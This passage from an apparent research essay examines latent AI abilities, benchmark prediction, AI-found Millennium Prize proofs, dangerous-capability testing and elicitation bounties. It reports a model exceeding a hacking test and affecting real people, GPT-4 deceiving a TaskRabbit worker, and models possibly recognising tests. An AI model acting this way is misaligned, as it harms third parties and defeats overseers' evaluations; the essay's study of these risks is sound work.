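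The evidence for the contingent world includes a second, much weaker factor in the scores, which Epoch calls "Claudiness". Models high on it were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. This matched what people took to be Anthropic's priorities at the time. The factor was only borderline significant, and Epoch calls the evidence weak. Epoch sees a stronger hint in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general ability were enough.

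Other departures from the pattern are larger, such as the 70-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 between two models that nearly tied on ARC-AGI-2. People depart from it even more. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done the reverse, so no single index can rank people and models correctly on both.

### Predicting a score nobody has measured

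A common factor is still useful for prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, then hid some and tried to recover them. Their method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights, then passes the weighted sum through a logistic curve to predict the score. Half the predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden score. For newly released models, five known scores were enough to predict the others with a median error of 4.8 points.

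Zhu ran a similar test on benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as operating a computer terminal or handling a bank's customers. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on these, compared with 46% for its release date and scale alone.

Both methods need existing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, because their method estimates each benchmark's weights from the scores of models that have already taken it. An untried ability has no scores, so in the logistic formula we would know the model's capability C but not the task's difficulty D. If the slope is 1 and our best guess is that D equals C, but D could be two units higher or lower, the expected score could be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

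A prediction's accuracy depends on how similar the comparison tasks are to the new one. The index should give a decent estimate for another written science exam, because plenty of similar exams exist. It is nearly useless for folding laundry, since the scores Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are concentrated in mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. Any estimate should probably also be a little lower, because developers have targeted most of the benchmarks behind the index but, by definition, not the new task.

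Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

### Problems nobody worked on, and problems everybody knew

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, because no model can have memorised a proof that nobody has found. They include both neglected and famous ones.

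The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of which hardly anyone had worked on. In January 2026, researchers reported trying Google's Gemini on 700 that a public database listed as open. Of the 13 they settled, Gemini appeared to have found new solutions to five, and the other eight already had published solutions that the database had missed. The researchers thought these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

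This supports the idea that some open problems are easy but neglected, though such problems were rare, since about 98% of the list remained open. A sweep of 700 problems can't devote much effort to each, so the 2% is better read as a minimum. More effort on a single problem has sometimes worked. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a problem Erdős had posed 80 years earlier.

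The Millennium Prize Problems have always had plenty of attention. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. The mathematician Terence Tao calls them "lighthouses" that attract the efforts of human scientists. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

One solution in 26 years is about what we would expect without a prize, if an earlier study by AI Impacts is a fair guide. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated how long they stay open, using the same Kaplan–Meier method as for the prizes above. About half were still open a century after they were posed, and the chance of a solution in any given year was roughly constant. At that rate, a conjecture has about a one in six chance of being solved within 26 years, so seven should yield 1.2 solutions on average. The prize money therefore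 made no visible difference, but seven problems are too few to reveal a modest effect, and these seven were probably harder than the typical conjecture on Wikipedia.

Then AI systems helped solve two of the remaining six in under eleven weeks. At the old rate, the chance of solving two that quickly would be below one in 10,000.

### Eighty-eight hours on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem statement allows. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on a model unavailable to the public, found the proof.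 A computer had checked it in the proof language Lean.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how its agents proved the Navier–Stokes result. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set its new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on that problem.

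The rumours that the goal was reachable were apparently exaggerated, but they led OpenAI to discover that it was. They concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two had recently proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity and are not a prize problem.

The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion tokens, 2,600 times the 50 million allowed for each attempt in the AISI hacking tests. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the whole effort's 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, several times the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that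 the company will not claim the prize.

The other 170 billion tokens went to the other problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI announced no solution to it. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI's attempt may have been brief, since nobody outside the company knows how it divided the tokens. Still, one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world failed to solve a problem that was solved with AI within the next eleven weeks.

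On the same day as the Riemann proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force.

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that Alpöge's proof has passed formal verification but says that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It is also still following the work on Navier–Stokes. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the prize record will still show only one of the seven problems as solved until at least late 2028.

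### Could earlier models have found the proofs?

OpenAI's internal model fairly clearly had a latent ability to solve the problem, which an enormous search brought out. The company had the model before 1 September and, as far as is known, did not train it further during the 88 hours. Someone who asked the same model for a proof in an ordinary conversation on 31 August would almost certainly have got nothing useful.

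The closest evidence about earlier models comes from Buckmaster and Alpöge, who worked on these equations for almost a year with Claude and with OpenAI's programming tool Codex, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol. They made their breakthrough on 15 August, before GPT-6 Astra came out. A language model generated the first proof of the Euler result, and they verified it in Lean a week later. So models from the summer of 2026 could already produce new proofs of this general kind when two experts directed them.

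The experts made a large contribution by choosing to study flows with an outside force, an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years and that few others were pursuing. AISLE's tests drew a similar complaint, that people had already picked out the right piece of code. It is also unclear which versions of Claude the experts used, so the Euler result does not show that publicly available models were sufficient.

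GPT-6 Astra's part in the Navier–Stokes proof was to translate the finished argument into Lean and check it, which took 17 hours. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. To test whether Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol could have found the proof, someone would have to give it the same agents, instructions and number of tokens as in the original run, with no internet access. The test would need a version whose training ended before September 2026, since later ones may have seen the proof. One such run with Astra would cost about $6.5 million at public prices and would produce no new theorem. Until someone runs this test, we can't know whether the public models of early September could have found the proof if they had been given 10,000 agents.

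The Riemann proof is even harder to credit to a model, because Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude on it, and there is no comparable run without an expert.

### Abilities that came along unasked

Tasks that AI systems learned to do without anyone competing to solve them complicate both sides of the argument about untapped abilities. They show that existing systems can truly lack an ability that later systems gain without anyone targeting it. In 2016, no prompt or harness would have made an existing system explain its own game play in good English, and a year of dedicated work might well have failed too. Better general language models supplied the ability within a few years, though their developers were working on other things.

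General progress in AI did not reach every milestone, though. AI had not folded laundry as well as people or won at Angry Birds by the dates researchers thought likely, even though language models had improved faster than they expected. The Navier–Stokes proof needed both a better general model and someone willing to spend millions of dollars applying it to one problem. OpenAI already had the model but started the search only when it heard a rumour.

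## How hard evaluators have tried to draw out dangerous abilities

People who test whether a model could help with a biological weapon usually have far fewer resources than OpenAI had for Navier–Stokes, and no rival is trying to beat their score. Their results still affect which safeguards a model gets, and sometimes whether a company releases it.

### From a score to a safeguard

AI developers have policies, called safety frameworks, that set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If a model tests below that level, OpenAI can argue that the model needs lighter safeguards because it cannot do serious harm. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. The main alternatives are to argue that the safeguards would prevent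 harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Governments run some tests themselves, as the UK's AISI does, and lawmakers increasingly rely on the companies' frameworks. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. None reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, so an outsider often can't tell which test result would have changed a decision. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice.

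An inability argument needs evidence that a model lacks an ability. That is much harder to get than evidence that the model has it, because one repeatable success proves an ability, but however many attempts fail, some prompt, harness or further training remains untried.

Evaluators can also miss harmful behaviour because it is rare. If a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of 10,000, a thousand independent attempts would all be harmless about 90% of the time, so a clean result would mean very little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a general proof that, below a certain rate of harm, no evaluation with a fixed limit on attempts can make a clean result informative, however varied the prompts. The proof assumes roughly independent attempts, so it leaves open how much evaluators could gain by studying each failed attempt and adapting the next, which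 is most of skilled elicitation.

A low score is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on an uncooperative model's abilities.

### Who tests for what

One 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model, gives a fair idea of how much effort goes into an outside test. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the research organisation METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had ten business days of access to assess how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called the assessment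 preliminary.

The table compares this with the other main areas of concern. Its last column covers attempts to raise scores on the dangerous task itself or a close substitute.

| Area | Who tests | Elicitation reported | Have outsiders competed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Developers, AISI, security companies | 2026: up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and some tests with safeguards off | Yes: Palisade's contests and DARPA's challenge |
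| Biology | Developers, specialist non-profits | 2025: further training by OpenAI. 2026: a published trial with beginners who had four hours' training | None known |
| Persuasion | Mainly academics | Not one of the three risks OpenAI's framework tracked in 2025 | None known |
| Autonomous replication | METR, with four developers | 2026: a pilot study of AI agents inside the companies, on a related risk | None known |
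| AI research | Developers, METR | 2026: ten business days of outside access to Mythos 5.1 | Partly: the NanoGPT Speedrun |

The replication row is an approximate match. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. A model would need some of the same skills, and others, to copy itself to outside computers and keep itself running.

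The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their 2025 models. The practices it found included flexible token limits in hacking tests, and five attempts per question in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These measures are sensible but take little effort, and neither involves the weeks of work on a harness that raised scores in the hacking re-tests.

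Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. That is a reasonable precaution, but it may lower some scores below what the model could achieve for real attackers, who will have internet access.

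### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The largest experiment on whether chatbots help people do dangerous biology took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Biologists routinely use the virus as a harmless carrier of genes.

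The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they fitted a model to all the tasks together and estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the others, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

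The trial was too small to rule out a serious effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the planners expected. They had assumed success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or do nothing. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a result of "no significant difference" should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to 64 / (64 + 95), or 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%.

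The help participants had in using the models matters at least as much. Everyone took a four-hour course on prompting and related skills before the groups separated. The AI group could then use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody coached them, and they had no special software for the work.

Participants sent about 23 prompts a day, 40% never uploaded an image, and they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong answers that beginners could not spot.

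Together the AI group spent roughly 11,000 hours in the laboratory. They were mostly beginners using ordinary chatbots in similar ways, so as a search for latent abilities, this counts for much less than 11,000 hours of varied expert work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Beginners did much better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to experts or past them. The only benchmark without a gain required long written answers on virology. So the models of the time had a lot of relevant knowledge, and the difficulty in Cambridge was turning it into successful laboratory work. It is unclear how much of that difficulty would have remained with a better interface and a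 month of practice.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. A company can't recall such a model or stop people from training it further, so testing only the released version would miss much of the risk. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an expert attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

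In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the modified model no longer refused to answer. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level, scored higher on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and about the same on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field.

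The training barely improved hacking. On simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints, and none of the other techniques the team tried added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Harness builders have sometimes fixed such faults, so the zero on simulated networks is probably less conclusive than it looks. The team acknowledges that its harnesses were simple and that more elaborate ones had improved results elsewhere. It also says it might have missed something because its training sets were small and OpenAI had filtered some knowledge out of the model's original training data.

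This is much closer to a competitive effort than the Cambridge trial was. Professionals tried to maximise a score, had some of the best training tools in the world, and tried several methods, moving on when the first did little. They looked for abilities the models could gain through training as well as latent ones, whereas the beginners could only use the models as they came.

The testing still lacked some important features of a contest. One team with one company's habits did the work, and nobody stood to win anything by beating its result. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, so a high score would have been inconvenient. The low scores would have been more convincing if an outside group had been offered a reward for proving the team wrong, though none of this means the team held back.

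The Cambridge trial has one advantage over the OpenAI study because it measured how well people performed hands-on laboratory work. People who score better on a written test about laboratory work may not succeed at it any more often.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers did not intend. Its case on misalignment begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The first limitation it lists is that those abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

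In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

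The reassurance therefore rests largely on an inability argument. A reviewer that broadly agreed with the conclusion doubted whether the methods behind it would have revealed a problem. In the effort model, this doubt corresponds to a large u, the chance that a search could never have worked. Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal report, not on new tests. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions.

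METR had much more access for its November assessment of whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, meant to give notice before an ability becomes dangerous. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

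One problem is that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, according to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model that scores near the top of every test might be just past the warning level or far beyond it, and more elicitation on the same tests won't show which.

### What the rules require, and what studies report

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most explicit rules on elicitation. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's underlying rules began on 2 August 2026.

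Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" and that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how people will use the model. The code's examples include more computing time per answer, better harnesses and tools, prompt engineering and further training. According to a companion summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give evaluators adequate access, for example to the version with the fewest safeguards.

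Matching likely misusers is the more demanding of the two standards. If every evaluator spends two weeks on a test, two weeks may count as the state of the art, even if a criminal group could spend six months on its harness. The code doesn't specify how much work either standard requires.

Academic papers often leave out the details a reader would need to check how much effort went into a score. The *Frontier Lag* audit, which Gringras and Salahshoor first posted in May 2026, found that only 36 of 3,052 full-text articles (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model they tested. About 72% described how they prompted the model, but under 6% of those on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to tools. Full disclosure is slowly becoming more common, rising from 0.6% of articles in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

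Small losses add up when several settings are poor. If nine poor settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, the model keeps 63% of its performance. If each reduces it by 10%, the model keeps only 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor also constructed an example for the programming benchmark SWE-bench in which nine downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The example is only an illustration, because six of the steps are estimates and the other three combine a worse setting with an older model.

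The audit covers fields such as medicine, law and education, not tests of dangerous abilities. Specialists at AISI or METR think about elicitation far more than a doctor who tries a chatbot on exam questions, so the 1.2% can't be applied to their work. Studies with negative conclusions did not test models significantly further behind the best available than studies with positive ones. The neglect of settings and newer models therefore looks like a general habit, and there is little sign that researchers choose weak models to show that AI fails.

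### What three expert-weeks can show

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous ability is latent, and evaluators then spend three expert-weeks looking for it and find nothing. How far the reader should lower that estimate depends on h, the rate per expert-week at which evaluators uncover an ability that is there.

Palisade's work on GPT-4o and the InterCode hacking puzzles gives a rate of about 0.46 a week, counting the team's five weeks as five expert-weeks. That rate is too high if several people worked full time. The team also got immediate feedback from the puzzles, so the rate for biology could be far lower. The two lower rates below are assumptions. The last column covers the case where outsiders later spend another 50 expert-weeks on the same model.

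| Rate per expert-week | Chance that three weeks would find a latent ability | Chance that it is latent after finding nothing | Chance that it is latent and outsiders find it later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.46 (InterCode) | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 29% | 18% |

The null result is quite informative at the fastest rate but hardly matters at the slowest. A reader who thinks all three rates equally likely should lower their estimate modestly, from 30% to about 22%. A 20% chance that the test itself was faulty would raise the 10% in the first row to 15%.

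The last column is highest in the middle row because evaluators will usually find the easy abilities themselves, and even outsiders may miss the hardest ones. The most likely surprises are abilities that evaluators will probably miss in a few weeks of work but outsiders will probably find over a year of scattered effort.

To have a 95% chance of finding a latent ability, evaluators would need about 6.5 expert-weeks at the fastest rate, 30 at the middle rate and 150 at the slowest. An outside evaluator with ten business days would need a large team to do 30 expert-weeks of work, and its members might duplicate each other's efforts.

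### Leaving room for later improvement

Safety frameworks can allow for this with a safety margin, requiring safeguards at a score below the dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need such margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also note that better harnesses can make new safeguards necessary even if the model hasn't changed. The EU code builds safety margins into its risk tiers, and Anthropic's early warning threshold does a similar job.

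There is no agreed way to choose the size of a buffer, but one option is to base it on the gains in the hacking re-tests. GPT-4o's score rose from 26 to 79 of the 85 InterCode tasks, or 62 percentage points, but a score that starts at 80% can't rise that much. Gains are therefore easier to compare as changes in the odds, meaning tasks solved divided by tasks failed. GPT-4o's odds rose by a factor of about 30, and GPT-4 Turbo's odds on Meta's memory-corruption tests rose by a factor of 9.

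Suppose a model would be dangerous if it solved half the tasks in a test, which is odds of 1 to 1. A ninefold buffer would require safeguards at odds of 1 to 9, or a score of 10%, and a thirtyfold buffer would require them at about 3%.

Buffers this large would catch many harmless models. They are probably also bigger than a careful evaluator needs, because people chose to re-test scores that looked suspiciously low. In AISI's tests, larger token budgets lengthened one model's time horizon on hacking tasks about sixfold, which suggests a smaller buffer. If eight-hour tasks were the danger point, safeguards should then begin when a model's time horizon reaches 80 minutes on a short-budget test.

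The evaluators' own progress is a better guide than a fixed factor. Suppose two teams each raise a score from 20% to 35% over three weeks. The first team's weekly gains are about 7, 5 and 3 points, which fit a rate of 0.46, and the effort model predicts only 5 more points from unlimited further work. The second team's gains are 5.5, 5 and 4.5 points, which fit a rate of 0.1, and the model predicts another 43 points, for a final score of 78%. Both teams would report 35%, but the second would need a much larger buffer.

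Three noisy weekly scores could not reliably distinguish these cases, and the method would miss a sudden breakthrough like the one in the Manufactoria experiment. Still, publishing weekly scores would take evaluators almost no extra work, and steady gains up to the deadline would be a clear sign that they had stopped too early.

### A latent ability may be hard to use

One objection is that doing harm with a model's ability takes much more than finding it. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence through many failures. Participants in the Cambridge trial had a stocked laboratory and could work on the steps separately, but about 94% still did not complete the core tasks.

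The reply is also persuasive for hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a professional-level set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance while searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

But a small chance of success can still grow a lot. Suppose an attack has four requirements, and a would-be attacker has an independent 20% chance of meeting each. The overall chance of success is 0.16%. If AI raises one of the four chances to 80%, the overall chance quadruples to 0.64%, which matters if many people try. Real obstacles are also not independent, since a well-funded group may already have everything it needs except the knowledge.

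It also matters whether other people can copy the hard part. A hacking harness is software, so one skilled developer can pass it on to thousands of people who could not have built it. Laboratory skill spreads much more slowly because each person has to practise, so the reply is stronger for biology than for cyberattacks.

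## Whether to offer prizes for finding dangerous abilities

An outside evaluator with ten business days cannot search very thoroughly for latent abilities. Paying strangers to search is one way to make the search longer and more varied. Petrov and Volkov, who reported on Palisade's two hacking contests, propose "elicitation bounties", in which a sponsor picks a dangerous skill and pays the teams that get AI models to score highest on it.

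Hundreds of hacking competitions take place every year, so Petrov and Volkov suggest that government agencies fund AI tracks at some of them. AI developers could use the same contests to check their own evaluations. The main attraction is the variety of approaches. An in-house team tends to reuse the harness it knows, and a fault in that harness can lower every score the team reports.

Palisade's contests give this argument mixed support. Outsiders did not raise the best score at the first event, although Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing for the high scores. Palisade's own entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with instructions for this kind of puzzle, solved as many challenges as any other agent. The second event is better evidence, because an outside agent did far better than any of Palisade's.

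The first contest was cheap. Even if the two entrants who reported their hours had won the whole $7,500 prize pool, they would have earned under $15 an hour. Most of the hours went into CAI, a start-up's hacking agent that presumably had other uses. A sponsor can't expect a finished harness to exist already for every dangerous skill.

### Earlier offers to outsiders

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues argued for similar bounties for bias and safety problems in AI, and in 2023 Rethink Priorities developed a detailed proposal for the safety bounties. In its preferred version, which is close to an elicitation bounty, an evaluator would publish a list of dangerous abilities that its own tests had not found and pay anyone who demonstrated one in a publicly available model. Rewards would range from $1,000 to $1 million.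 Rethink Priorities expected nobody to win the top prizes and thought a trial would cost about $500,000, plus four months of staff time.

If nobody wins a prize like that, the sponsor may learn very little. A ranked contest like Palisade's scores every entrant, so the sponsor learns something even when all of them fall short.

Most schemes so far have paid for something other than higher scores. METR bought new test tasks. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a later Palisade scheme that rewarded examples of AI agents misbehaving. The UK AISI came closer to an elicitation bounty because it also offered to buy or license harnesses that made models perform better.

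| Scheme | What it paid for | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | Examples of problematic answers | 20 prizes of $500 in credits, from 1,500 entries |
| METR's task bounty, closed November 2024 | New test tasks | $300 for each hour a professional would need to do the task |
| UK AISI's bounty, November 2024 to March 2025 | New tests, and better harnesses | Roughly £100–200 per hour of development for a successful test |
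| Palisade's AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | High scores on hacking puzzles | $7,500 in total |
| Palisade's Misalignment Bounty, August to September 2025 | Examples of misbehaviour | $250–1,000 each for 9 of 295 entries |

AISI's scheme was more like commissioning work than offering a prize. Applicants sent in proposals, and AISI paid for finished work that met its criteria. Applicants knew roughly what they would earn, but AISI had to judge in advance whose ideas were promising. It extended the first deadline because interest was higher than it had expected.

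A large number of entries doesn't guarantee useful ones. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the 1,500 entries in OpenAI's contest had taught the company anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design. Open entry doesn't guarantee varied winners either. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found five programmes, four of them open to people who could not code, but the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds.

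### Who entered Palisade's contest

Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on AI hacking tools. None accepted, and most never replied. It also invited three researchers and two leading AI laboratories, and one from each group accepted. One start-up, the maker of CAI, entered without an invitation. So did three individuals, although Petrov and Volkov name only two teams in that category. So three of the five outside teams they name came uninvited, including CAI, which finished ahead of every other AI agent.

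Petrov and Volkov expected start-ups to want the publicity of beating most human teams. They now suspect that these companies either serve particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, or already prove themselves in other ways, such as bug-bounty rankings. The Society of Arts had a similar problem with inventors who had better uses for their inventions.

More money might not have helped much. According to Rethink Priorities, users of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne repeatedly say in surveys that they care more about learning new skills than about money, and fewer than 1% of accounts have ever earned a cash prize. Victorian manufacturers also valued publicity above cash, but a leaderboard only attracts companies whose customers look at it.

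An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if capable entrants are known to have tried. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain latent ability, and that capable entrants would find it 95% of the time. If the sponsor knows that such entrants tried and failed, the chance falls to 2%. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone capable tried, it falls to 18%, and if nobody capable tried, it stays at 30%. If the sponsor announces only that nobody won, readers can't tell which of these figures applies.

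Experts might also stay away because they have looked at the task and think it hopeless, which would be a reason to lower the estimate. But AI agents went on to solve nearly every challenge in the contest that the nine start-ups turned down, so the start-ups' absence did not mean that the challenges were too hard.

### Could a prize do harm?

A prize might spread the very ability that its sponsor wants to detect. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists four things that could help the wrong people: the results, the test questions, the elicitation methods and any models that evaluators have trained to be dangerous. The paper also repeats the observation that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof began with a rumour of someone else's success, which shows how strongly the belief that something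 is possible can motivate others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share".

Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Rethink Priorities that if a model has a dangerous use, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find it anyway, and a bounty makes it likelier that well-meaning people find it first. This is persuasive when a company runs the model on its own servers and can respond by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model, but not when people have already downloaded it. The argument also applies only to attackers who could have built the harness themselves, not to those who could only copy a published one.

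A prize might also teach dangerous skills to people who later misuse them. Rice said it is exceptionally rare for someone to learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime, and that criminal groups run their own training. Rice is not neutral, because HackerOne makes its money from bounties. Still, the claim is plausible for hacking, where skilled people can earn a good legal living. It is much less clear that the same would be true of people who learn to get weapons advice out of a chatbot.

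Contestants could also do damage while practising. In an early test of GPT-4, evaluators had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Rethink Priorities worried that less careful contestants might send real phishing emails. Even professionals find it hard to contain these tests. After Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people during the UK AISI's hacking tests, the institute published an update in October 2026 on its security changes "and the work that remains".

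In 2023, Rethink Priorities thought a trial of bounties would be fairly safe. But it was not confident that bounties would stay beneficial as models improved, and it recommended reviewing the danger every year. An open contest in which people work from home to test the models of late 2026 for dangerous abilities looks hard to defend.

Another objection is that contest scores may not carry over to real use. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked for tests with "construct validity", meaning that systems with high scores perform well in the real world and systems with low scores perform poorly. High scores on hacking puzzles may not predict real-world performance, because each puzzle has a solution and no defender is trying to stop the attack.

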